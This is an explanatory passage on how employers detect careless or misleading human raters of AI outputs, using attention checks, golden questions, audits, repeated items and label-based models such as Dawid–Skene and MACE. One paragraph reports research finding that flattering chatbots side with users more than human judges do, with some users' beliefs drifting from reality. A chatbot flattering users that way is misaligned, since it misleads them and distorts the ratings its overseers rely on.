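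Accountability can reduce errors by people who supervise machines. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Some students failed to notice problems that the aid had missed, and some followed its recommendations even when better information contradicted them. Students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

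This is closer to approving an AI's work than proofreading is, although a student in a simulator has a short task and a researcher nearby. The result also depends on what people are accountable for. Contractors who are accountable for their speed have a reason to check less.

Holding raters accountable can also skew their judgements of taste, because it is easier to explain that one poem broke a rule than that the other was more moving. Raters who have to defend every choice may favour qualities that are easy to describe, and the developer could mistake the resulting agreement among raters for better judgement.

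### When the judge wants to approve

Raters with a stake in being right have a reason to check their answers, but if their stake is in a particular answer, they have a reason to stop checking once they have an excuse for it.

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers on Planet Hunters, a website where the public looks for planets in telescope data, with workers paid under three different schemes. The form of payment affected the workers' biases even when the wage was the same. Payment could similarly bias people who rate AI outputs. A rater who earns a bonus for each reported error will look harder for errors, but will also have a reason to report doubtful ones.

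People who use AI agents often have a stake in approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the user wants the agent to achieve a goal but also has to decide whether each step is safe. Suppose a programmer's agent proposes a command that would save an hour's work, worth $60, but has a 1% chance of destroying shared files. That would cost the programmer $1,000 and colleagues $20,000. The programmer's expected loss is only $10, so approving looks worthwhile, but the whole team's expected loss is $210, so the command should not run.

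The programmer in this example has a large personal stake and may have checked the command thoroughly, but most of the harm would fall on other people. More care doesn't solve this, because even with a perfect estimate of the risk, the programmer would still have reason to approve the command.

Users can also be biased judges when only they bear the consequences. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that flattering chatbots take the user's side more often than human judges do, and that users prefer and trust them more. They also cite a study of conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality while they still rated the conversations highly. An outsider with no feelings about the user's argument might be more likely to notice that the chatbot was agreeing too easily.

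One remedy is to separate the two roles, as many companies do when they bar employees from approving payments they requested. Mitchell and colleagues focus instead on helping the overseer through interfaces that interrupt routine approval, training on the signs of fatigue, and rotation between people. These measures could help a user who wants to check but has stopped paying attention, though they do less about one who understands the risk and is happy for colleagues to bear it.

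A separate rater or approver lacks some of the user's knowledge, so it makes sense to divide the questions between them. The user can judge whether an answer was useful, and someone else can judge whether it was accurate or whether an action could harm other people. But a separate approver who gains nothing from approval may also lose nothing by approving without looking, so the employer has to find out whether that person is checking at all.

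## Which tests placed among the tasks reveal a rater who is not trying?

An employer can't see how hard a rater is thinking, but can slip in items that careful and careless raters will tend to answer differently. An *attention check* is an item that includes an instruction to select a particular answer. A *golden question* has a known answer and looks like the ordinary items around it. A repeated item is one the rater has already judged. The employer can also have an expert re-label part of a rater's work. Telling a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of the work can take about 30 items or nearly 3,000, depending on the test.

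### Attention checks

Attention checks take seconds to answer and don't require an expert to write the answer key. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three checks in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded the labels of anyone who failed two.

A rule that flags raters who fail at least two of three checks is lenient. On a form with two options, it flags someone who guesses on everything only half the time. It flags a rater with η = 0.8, who judges 80% of items with care and guesses on the rest, about 3% of the time.

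Careful people sometimes fail too. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examined a survey with four checks, one of which asked for people's favourite colour but told them to tick both red and green. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each check, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Given these figures, more than half of the people who failed another check, about websites, must have passed the one about colours.

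Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate what share of a group was paying attention, provided that errors on different checks are unrelated among people with the same attentiveness and background. In a second experiment, 66% of people answered all three comprehension questions correctly on the first try, but the method estimated that 84% had understood the material. An employer who demanded a perfect score would have rejected many people who understood it. Because the method estimates how many people were attentive, it is less help in deciding whether to dismiss a particular rater.

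*Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) looked for inattentive people in the patterns of their survey answers. It found that strict instructions gave a clearer standard for testing this method than comprehension questions or people's own reports of their attention.

Passing an attention check shows only that the rater read the instruction. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers on Prolific to label TikTok comments. For each comment, raters said whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Two of the eight failed a 50-comment qualification test. One passed two of three attention checks, short of the required 80%. The other passed the checks but had an average pairwise kappa of only 0.13 with the other raters on the second question. The six who stayed averaged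 0.49 on that question in the next round.

The candidate with the low kappa may have been trying. Guessing alone would produce a kappa that low only if they guessed on roughly two-thirds of the comments or more. Each check dictated the answers to both questions, so someone guessing that often would have had about a one-in-ten chance of passing three checks. It seems more likely that the candidate drew the line between criticism of immigration policy and hostility differently. In an earlier pilot, ten raters who had to judge hostility in a single question reached a kappa of 0.175, and Hakimi and colleagues concluded that they had drawn this line inconsistently.

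*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) mostly responded to quality problems in its preference dataset by giving raters more guidance, but it also removed more than 350 raters who failed multiple checks.

### Golden questions

A golden question tests both whether the rater can do the job and whether they are reading. For preference labels, it is hard to find pairs of responses with a right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two histories of the bed as an example of a pair to avoid. Both run from simple platforms to adjustable beds, so the employer learns nothing about the rater from which one they prefer.

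They propose using a reward model to find better candidates:

1. Score both responses in every pair and convert the gap between the scores into a predicted preference.
2. Keep the pairs for which the prediction is closest to 0% or 100%.
3. Ask human experts to remove any that are still debatable.
4. Mix the remaining pairs in with the ordinary work.

On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by model confidence. That is good enough to shortlist pairs for expert review, but an employer who skipped the review could penalise raters for correcting the model.

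Some tasks allow a simpler method. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, and the researchers included two pairs in which the responses were identical. Anyone who read them should have given the top score. (So would someone who gave everything the top score.)

Two golden questions are too few to judge one person. A rater with η = 0.8 has a 90% chance of getting each one right and an 81% chance of getting both right. If careful raters never make mistakes, it takes 29 questions to have a 95% chance of catching this rater in at least one mistake. If careful raters get 5% wrong, one mistake no longer proves that a rater is guessing, and the employer needs about 107 questions to keep the chance of passing the rater who guesses and the chance of failing a careful one at 5% each. Liu, Cai and colleagues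 recommend a few tens to a hundred. The employer pays for these labels without learning anything new about the outputs, but can use the same questions for many raters.

Golden questions test whether raters are careful on easy pairs, so they can miss a rater who skims. Such a rater may notice that one response refuses a dangerous request and the other helps with it, but miss a wrong date in an essay. Choosing the pairs with a reward model can also bias the answer key. If the model scores long responses higher, the key will usually mark the longer response as better, and raters who always pick it will do well. The employer can prevent this by choosing golden questions in which the shorter response is better about half the time.

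### The experiment with 90 raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared golden questions with instructed checks in an experiment on Prolific. Each of 90 raters chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Seven pairs were ordinary items with fairly clear answers, and two were tests. For half the raters, the tests were golden questions on which the reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction on which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right.

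| Type of test | Accuracy on ordinary items, passed both tests | Accuracy, failed at least one | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good raters from poor ones better than instructions placed in the prompt did. This makes sense, because a rater can follow such an instruction without reading either response. The instruction could also conflict with the task. In one version, the instruction was to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex, although the raters' job was to choose the safer response.

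The advantage is small, though. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one item out of seven. With 45 raters in each group, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 5 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for golden questions, and their resemblance to the real work is a stronger argument for them.

A larger gap also doesn't prove that golden questions are better at detecting low effort. The golden questions and the ordinary items called for the same judgement about safety, so a rater who misunderstood "safer" would do badly on both. Identifying that rater helps an employer who only wants accurate labels, but not one who has to choose between offering a bonus and rewriting the instructions.

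Most raters who failed a golden question were probably doing some real work. They averaged 81% on the ordinary items, while people who guessed on everything would average 50%. If careful raters got every ordinary item right, 81% would correspond to an η of about 0.62.

### Expert audits

In an expert audit, the employer draws a random sample of a rater's finished labels and asks an expert to judge the same items. The employer then decides whether the rater agreed with the expert often enough. An audit covers the real work, including the hard cases that golden questions leave out.

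For most preference data, audits need a lot of items. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated the best result that any audit could achieve, even one that knew exactly what share of careful people preferred each response. They showed that the chance of passing a careless rater and the chance of failing a careful one must add up to at least

½e^(−nD)

where n is the number of audited items and D measures how differently careless and careful raters label a typical pair. If careful people split 90–10 on every pair, D is fairly large, and bringing the two errors down to a total of 10% takes at least 55 items when the choice is between η = 0.8 and η = 1. If they split 60–40, it takes at least 1,900, because careful and careless labels then look almost the same.

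Liu and colleagues applied the bound to four datasets. Reducing the total error to a reasonable level took roughly 100 to 500 audited items per rater for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. It took far fewer for Skywork, because most of its pairs have a clear winner. In their example, a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly audit would mean re-labelling a few hundred of them for every rater. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead, but would then need a way to assess them.

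These numbers may be somewhat too high. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Liu and colleagues used a preference model to estimate how people would split, and adjusted it so that its percentages matched the existing labels on average. If such a model can't predict which response people prefer, it will give a figure close to 50% even for a pair on which they agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues found the clear pairs for their experiment in PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it is the dataset with the closest calls of the four.

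Auditing a pool of raters as a whole takes much less work than auditing each rater. Hakimi and colleagues asked one expert to re-label 120 comments without seeing the raters' answers, and the expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of them. This is useful evidence about the majority labels, but it doesn't show which of the six raters were careful.

### Why counting agreements wastes most of an audit

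The obvious way to score an audit is to count how often the rater and the expert agree. Liu and colleagues show that the expected rate is

(1 + cη)/2

where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. For a single pair, c is (2p − 1)(2pₑ − 1), where p is the share of careful raters who prefer response A and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. The employer needs the average over all pairs. It is 1 if everybody always agrees, and 0.3 if about 77% of careful raters, and 77% of experts, prefer the same response in every pair.

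With c = 0.3, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 agrees 62% of the time. Telling these two rates apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 2,800 items. A rater who labels 1,000 items a week would need almost three weeks to produce that many. If the expert earned $50 an hour and spent two minutes on each item, the audit would cost about $4,700.

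This is far more items than the best possible audit needs, because the count gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose everyone agrees on 30% of the pairs and the other 70% are pure toss-ups. The average c is again 0.3, so the count needs about 2,800 items. But disagreements on the toss-ups contain no information about effort. An auditor who knew which pairs were clear would look only at those. A careful rater is never wrong on them, while a rater with η = 0.8 is wrong 10% of the time. Those mistakes would occur in 3% of all audited items, so 99 items would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

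Real auditors don't know exactly how the public would split on each pair. They can get some of the benefit of knowing by asking the expert to mark the pairs with an obvious winner and ignoring disagreements on the rest. The marked pairs then work much like golden questions, except that they are chosen after the rater has answered them.

The employer also needs to know c to use the count, because a fully careful rater would have the same 62% agreement rate if c were 0.24.

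### Repeated items

Asking raters to judge the same item twice checks them against their own earlier answers, without comparing them with anyone else. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, each annotator saw 40 early items from every batch again later, under new identifiers. The annotators didn't know which items were repeats, and the researchers used the second labels to measure whether judgements had drifted.

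Liu and colleagues model the result with a number δ (delta), which measures a careful rater's own inconsistency. A careful rater gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − δ/2, and a rater who guesses does so with probability ½. The overall chance of a match is

η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

How well a repeated item detects a rater who is not trying does not depend on the share of people who prefer response A. A pair that splits the public evenly is still useful, as long as each person has a stable preference. Repeated items are therefore most valuable for the close calls that make expert audits so expensive.

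If δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches their first answer 95% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 does so 86% of the time. For a 5% error each way, the employer needs about

[1.645 × (√(0.86 × 0.14) + √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.86)]² ≈ 107

repeated items, with a pass mark of about 98. (In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.) At $0.50 a label, the repeats would cost about $54. The table gives the number of items for each test at the same error rates, except that in the first row a careful rater never fails.

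| Test | Expected score, η = 0.8 | Expected score, η = 1 | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions, careful raters always right | 90% | 100% | 29 |
| Golden questions, careful raters right 95% of the time | 86% | 95% | 107 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 86% | 95% | 107 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.64 | 64% | 68% | About 1,900 |
| Agreements with an expert, c = 0.3 | 62% | 65% | About 2,800 |

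Repeated items work better than the simple expert count whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. Liu and colleagues expect this to be the usual case because careful people should be consistent. In one set of simulations they set δ to 0.02, which means a rater would contradict themselves on 1% of repeats.

Real raters can be much less consistent. The 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply the table's δ of 0.64 if all the raters were careful. Raters chose the same side 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The true δ is probably lower, since some raters may have guessed and the form let them change their answer to "about the same". But an employer who assumed δ = 0.02 would have judged most of these raters careless.

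The employer therefore needs a good estimate of δ, which repeated items alone can't provide. A match rate of 86% could come from a rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, or from a fully careful rater with δ = 0.28, because effort and stability appear only as a product, just as effort and clarity do in agreement between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues' work on non-attitudes suggests that δ is high on the close calls where repeated items are supposed to help most. Repeating only the pairs about which the rater had a strong view would lower δ but lose some of the advantage on close calls.

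The formula also assumes that care depends on the item, so a rater who read a pair carefully the first time will do so again. If raters instead decide each time whether to read carefully, their answers match by more than luck only when both readings are careful, and η in the formula becomes η². A rater with η = 0.8 would then match their earlier answers only 79% of the time, and about 41 repeats would be enough to expose them. However, an employer who used the original formula would estimate their η at 0.64 and think them much lazier than they are.

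Learning can also make raters inconsistent, because someone who comes to understand the guidelines better should change some answers. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. They worked faster the second time, and their agreement with their own earlier labels was modest, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for everyone else. The paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

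Repeats also have drawbacks. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that they take time and money, and cites a warning from Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the alpha measure is named, that retesting can make people careless or lead tired raters to relax their standards.

### Raters who pass without trying

Some careless raters are perfectly consistent. The next table shows the results to expect from different raters when the form has two options, the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and the employer swaps the order of the responses in every repeat.

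| Rater | Attention checks passed | Golden questions right | Same choice on repeats | Agreement with an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Careful, but misunderstood the guidelines | Nearly all | Few | Nearly all | Low |
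| Careful, but has no opinion on close calls | Nearly all | Nearly all | 50% on close calls | 50% on close calls |
| Careful, with unusual taste | Nearly all | Most | Nearly all | Below average |

Swapping the order of the two responses in a repeated pair matters because a rater who always picks the first response would otherwise match their earlier choice every time and look like the most careful person in the pool. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* swapped the responses in its repeated pairs and left at least 12 items between the original and the repeat.

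Swapping the order of the responses doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer one, because length doesn't depend on position. Golden questions where the shorter response is better will expose this rater, and so will attention checks, unless the rater reads each prompt before picking by length. An employer who relied on repeated items alone would rank this rater above a careful person who sometimes changes their mind, because picking by length gives the same answer every time.

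Memory can also inflate consistency. Suppose raters recognise 30% of the repeats and copy their earlier answer. With δ = 0.1, the match rate for a rater with η = 0.8 rises from 86% to 90%. If the employer keeps the pass mark at 98 out of 107, this rater's chance of passing rises from about 5% to about a third. A longer gap before the repeat gives raters more time to forget their earlier answer, but also to change their minds.

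Raters may also learn to recognise test items, and their results then no longer show how they treat the rest of the work.

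## What do a rater's labels, timing and written reasons reveal?

When several people label the same items, an employer can use the labels to estimate how reliable each person is, without knowing any of the right answers. Raters can't learn to recognise this test because it consists of their ordinary work. Timing, answer patterns and written reasons add clues that the labels lack.

### Estimating the answers and the raters together

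An employer who knew the right answers could grade the raters, and one who knew which raters were reliable could work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way out of this circle for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true response. For a choice between responses A and B, a common version of the method works like this:

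1. Take the share of raters who chose A as the probability that A is right.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate an *error table* for each rater: how often the rater says A when A is right, and B when B is right.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability that A is right for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

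Suppose four raters judge five pairs, and Dan picks at random. The last three columns give the estimated probability that A is right.

| Pair | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | 100% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 1% | Under 1% |
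| 5 | A | A | B | B | 50% | 68% | 94% |

The starting probabilities that A is right add up to 2.5. Ann chose A on pairs 1, 3 and 5, where they add up to 2.25, so the first estimate is that she chooses A 90% of the time when A is right. The same calculation for B gives 70%. Ben's figures are the same as Ann's, Cat's are 70% and 90%, and Dan's are 50% and 70%.

A majority vote can't settle pair 5. If A is right, the chance of getting these four answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.1215. If B is right, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.0567. The probability for A is 0.1215 / (0.1215 + 0.0567), or 68%. The second round uses the improved probabilities to recalculate the error tables. In the new tables, Dan says A about 38% of the time when A is right and 43% when B is right, so Dan's vote has little effect on the result, and the probability for A rises to 94%.

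Five pairs are far too few to justify that much confidence. The confidence comes mostly from Ann and Ben agreeing every time, which the method treats as evidence that both are right. But they could also have agreed because both picked the longer response.

In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid–Skene method recovered the right label more often than a majority vote, by six to seven percentage points when some voters were adversarial and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. Weighting each vote by the voter's reliability barely helped. With three voters it was no more accurate than a simple majority, presumably because one voter can outvote the other two only with more weight than both combined. These conditions favour Dawid–Skene, since the simulated voters made their mistakes independently.

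### Why a rater who is always wrong is useful

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, condense the error table into a single number. Write α for the chance that a rater says A when A is right, and β for the chance that the rater says B when B is right. The *spammer score* is

(α + β − 1)²

It is 0 when the rater's answers don't depend on the truth, and 1 when they reveal it completely. In the table, A is the response on the left, and every pair has a right answer.

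| Rater | α | β | Spammer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses on one item in five (η = 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Flips a coin every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always picks the left response | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the worse response half the time, otherwise guesses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the worse response | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A low score is bad, despite the name. If a rater who is always wrong picks A, then B is the better response. The Dawid–Skene method reverses a saboteur's labels without anyone identifying the saboteur first. A saboteur's labels are useless to the employer only if they are right half the time, because they are then no more informative than a coin flip.

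This works only while saboteurs are outnumbered. The same labels would be just as likely if every right answer were the opposite of what the method estimates and every error table were reversed to match. The method arrives at the version in which most raters are right because it starts from the majority vote.

The spammer score also avoids a problem with plain accuracy. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time but has a spammer score of 0. But the score doesn't show why a rater is uninformative. Raykar and Yu's spammers include people who don't understand the criteria, people who don't look at what they're labeling, and bots posing as people. Their algorithm repeatedly removes low-scoring raters and re-estimates the labels. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer raters.

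### Estimating how often a rater guesses

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, model how raters guess. On each item, a rater either gives the right answer, with probability θ, or ignores the item and draws an answer from a personal probability distribution. The method estimates θ and this distribution for each rater. If a rater guesses by coin flip, θ equals the commitment rate η on items with a right answer.

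Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. They measured how well θ correlated with raters' actual accuracy.

| Task | Raters | Correlation, MACE | Correlation, raw agreement | Correlation, Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Which event came first? | 76 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
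| Which sense of a word is meant? | 34 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Kappa did badly on word senses because nearly everyone correctly gave the same few labels. MACE was much better at ranking raters than at improving the final labels. A majority vote was right on 90%, 93% and 99% of items in the three tasks, and MACE was right on 93%, 94% and 99%. Leaving out the 10% of items on which MACE was least certain brought its accuracy to 95%, 97% and 99%.

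The correlations come from a version of MACE that starts from the assumption that almost every rater either tries or doesn't care, with few in between. A rater who guesses on one item in five doesn't fit that assumption, although enough labels will outweigh it. MACE also assumes that raters who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A careful rater who lacks the skill will therefore look like someone who guesses. So will a saboteur, because MACE has no way to represent someone who knows the answer and gives the opposite.

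### When a careful minority looks careless

All these methods assume that each item has one right answer and that, given the answer, raters make their mistakes independently. The basic versions also assume that a rater is equally reliable on easy and hard items. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, relaxes the last assumption. It sets the chance of a correct label at

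1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

When an item's ease is 0, every rater has a 50% chance of labeling it correctly, whatever their ability, so a mistake on a very hard item is weak evidence about the rater.

GLAD still depends on there being a right answer, and questions of value may not have one. Suppose seven raters prefer a blunt tone and three prefer a gentle one, and every pair of outputs contains one of each. Because the three always disagree with the majority, the Dawid–Skene method would reverse their labels and count them as three more votes for bluntness.

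Tastes may more commonly clash on only some of the pairs. If everyone agrees on half of them, the three dissenting raters match the majority half the time, which gives them a spammer score of 0. MACE would estimate that they guess on every item. Yet they could have considered every label carefully, and they would give the same answers if asked again.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this kind of filtering removes the wrong people. Of the 22 datasets they looked at, only two had both individual labels and known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 MTurk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE, by average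 kappa, and by CrowdTruth, a method based on weighted agreement, then removed the lowest-ranked.

On the MTurk survey, no method at any cut-off classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing someone improves accuracy only if that person is a spammer, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody, but they were most accurate when they removed only 2–4% of raters. That is at most five people, so at those cut-offs they could have caught at most about a quarter of the 19 spammers.

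Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues also note an earlier study in which CrowdTruth classified raters with 88% accuracy, only three percentage points above the accuracy of keeping every rater in DICES-350.

Most of the spammers had labels similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their labels were less random than a careful person's. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial raters who answered at random, all three methods detected them fairly well. When the artificial raters always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, while MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

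The dataset creators used attention checks, other data about the work and the labels themselves to identify the original spammers, and they may have made mistakes. If some of the "spammers" were careful people who had failed a check, no method could have told them apart from the rest. The results are still a strong reason not to dismiss people based on their labels alone when the questions are matters of opinion.

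*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts how OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in their early work on training chatbots with human feedback. OpenAI filtered raters by agreement, while Anthropic banned only a few people whose data was very poor. Anthropic's researchers hoped that diverse data would be as good value as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

### Methods for preference data

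*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies error tables to comparisons of responses and allows the true preference to be a tie. It scores each rater by averaging the table's entries for correct labels, and it drops pairs that the model predicts are ties. A rater who always picks the worse response scores lower than one who guesses, even though the first rater's labels contain more information.

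The paper argues that the score doesn't unfairly penalise raters who received many ambiguous pairs, because the method estimates the true preferences at the same time. This seems optimistic. When the model estimates the odds at 50–50, a rater gets half credit for either choice, so careful judgement scores no better than guessing on those pairs.

Error tables need several labels per item, but a chatbot user is usually the only person who rates the answers to their own question. Cai and Li get around this by showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, then under the commitment-rate formula a user picks it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). The company estimates each user's η from how often they pick the stronger model's response, without reading any of the responses.

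The company has to know μ, because a fully careful user with μ = 0.6 gives the same results as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate μ from a few tens of comparisons. They also assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone. A user who asks simple questions that both models answer well will have a μ close to a half and will look careless, as will a user who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies.

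Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users because they could not hire real ones. In most experiments, 400 users each made 50 comparisons, and a reward model was used in place of careful judgement. They trained a model on either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated η, then measured how often the trained model beat the original.

| How often careful people prefer the stronger model (μ) | All users | Top 80% by estimated η | Top users by true η |
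| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

These gains show that the filter works when users' behavior matches the formula exactly. Finding partly careless users is much harder than finding those who always guess. Telling η = 0.8 from η = 1 with a 5% chance of error each way would take about 65 comparisons if μ is 0.98, but about 950 if μ is 0.74. A large gap between the models reduces the number of comparisons needed, but users then see many poor answers. Cai and Li found that their filter gave the best training results at a moderate gap.

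### Timing and answer patterns

The time a rater takes is useful because it doesn't depend on which answer they prefer. Most adults read at roughly 240 words a minute, so two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes. A rater who chooses after 10 seconds has not read both.

A careful rater doesn't always need to read the whole output. In the goldfish example, one poem breaks the rule at its first word. A fixed minimum time would also penalise raters who were following instructions, such as the Telus workers who had five minutes to judge a three-hour video. A slow answer is weak evidence of care, because a rater can leave the page open while doing something else.

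A better check is whether a rater takes longer over longer responses. Someone who spends 20 seconds on both a 100-word pair and a 1,000-word pair is probably not reading the longer one, whatever their normal reading speed. Fleisig and colleagues recommend timing as an additional signal, but they tested only methods based on labels, so their error rates don't apply to timing.

Long runs of one answer are easy to spot, but careful raters produce them too. Suppose the form shows the two responses in random order, so that a careful rater picks left and right equally often. Over 1,000 labels, this rater has about a 62% chance of giving the same answer at least ten times in a row. The chance of a run of 20 is about 0.1%, so flagging runs of that length would still wrongly flag around ten of 10,000 careful raters. On a task where 90% of items deserve the same label, any given 20 items have a 12%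 chance of all deserving it, so a run of 20 is not unusual.

Checking for runs of identical labels can catch the fixed answers that Fleisig and colleagues found among the more recognisable spammers, but it can't catch random clicking, which produces the same runs as careful choices in random order.

Position bias is easier to measure. A rater who picks the left response without reading on one item in five, and judges the rest carefully, will choose left 60% of the time. Telling this rater from one who chooses left 50% of the time takes about 265 labels, again with a 5% chance of error each way. That is more than the 107 repeated items in the earlier example, but the employer was buying these ordinary labels anyway. Careful people may also lean slightly towards whichever response they read first, so it is fairer to compare a rater with the average for the whole pool than with 50%.

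### Asking for reasons

A written reason can separate causes that produce the same label. Among the raters who chose the rule-breaking goldfish poem, the one who misunderstood the rule might write that both poems follow it. The one who honestly disagreed might write that the rule mattered less than the verse. A rater who had read neither would have to write something that could apply to any poem. (A saboteur could simply lie.)

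Chew and colleagues used written reasons to test their framework for separating the sources of disagreement. In their dataset, four people read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same people reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were.

In the fitted models, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. The odds of disagreeing with the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. This suggests that many of the disagreements were considered judgements rather than slips, though rereading their own explanations may have persuaded annotators again.

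Chew and colleagues also found that some annotators accepted reasoning from certain colleagues more often than from others, which they take as a sign of genuine differences in interpretation. But the pairings include annotators reviewing their own work, so part of this effect may be people agreeing with themselves. The researchers also measured ambiguity from the pattern of labels, so its link with disagreement is less surprising. The study had only four annotators, so it is better evidence that the method can be applied than that most disagreement is sincere.

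The largest use of written reasons here is Community Alignment, a preference dataset that a Meta-led team collected in 2025 for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, who chose the best of four responses. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, so they had less reason to rush than people paid by the label.

All annotators first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of the tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant. For example, a request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and an offer to book a cruise. Annotators also had to explain every choice, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A group of 500 annotators could move on only when it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least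 85% of its graded explanations were of medium or high quality.

The group standard was fairly lenient. Someone who guesses among four responses passes a quarter of the tests, so a group could reach 85% even if a fifth of its members guessed on everything. The team also removed individuals who failed two or more tests. But 9% of ten tasks is about one test per person, so few people could have failed two during training unless the tests were unevenly spread.

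During the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Over the whole programme, it removed more than 350 people, roughly one for every ten in the final dataset. The paper doesn't break this total down by type of check or estimate how many of those removed were careful, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

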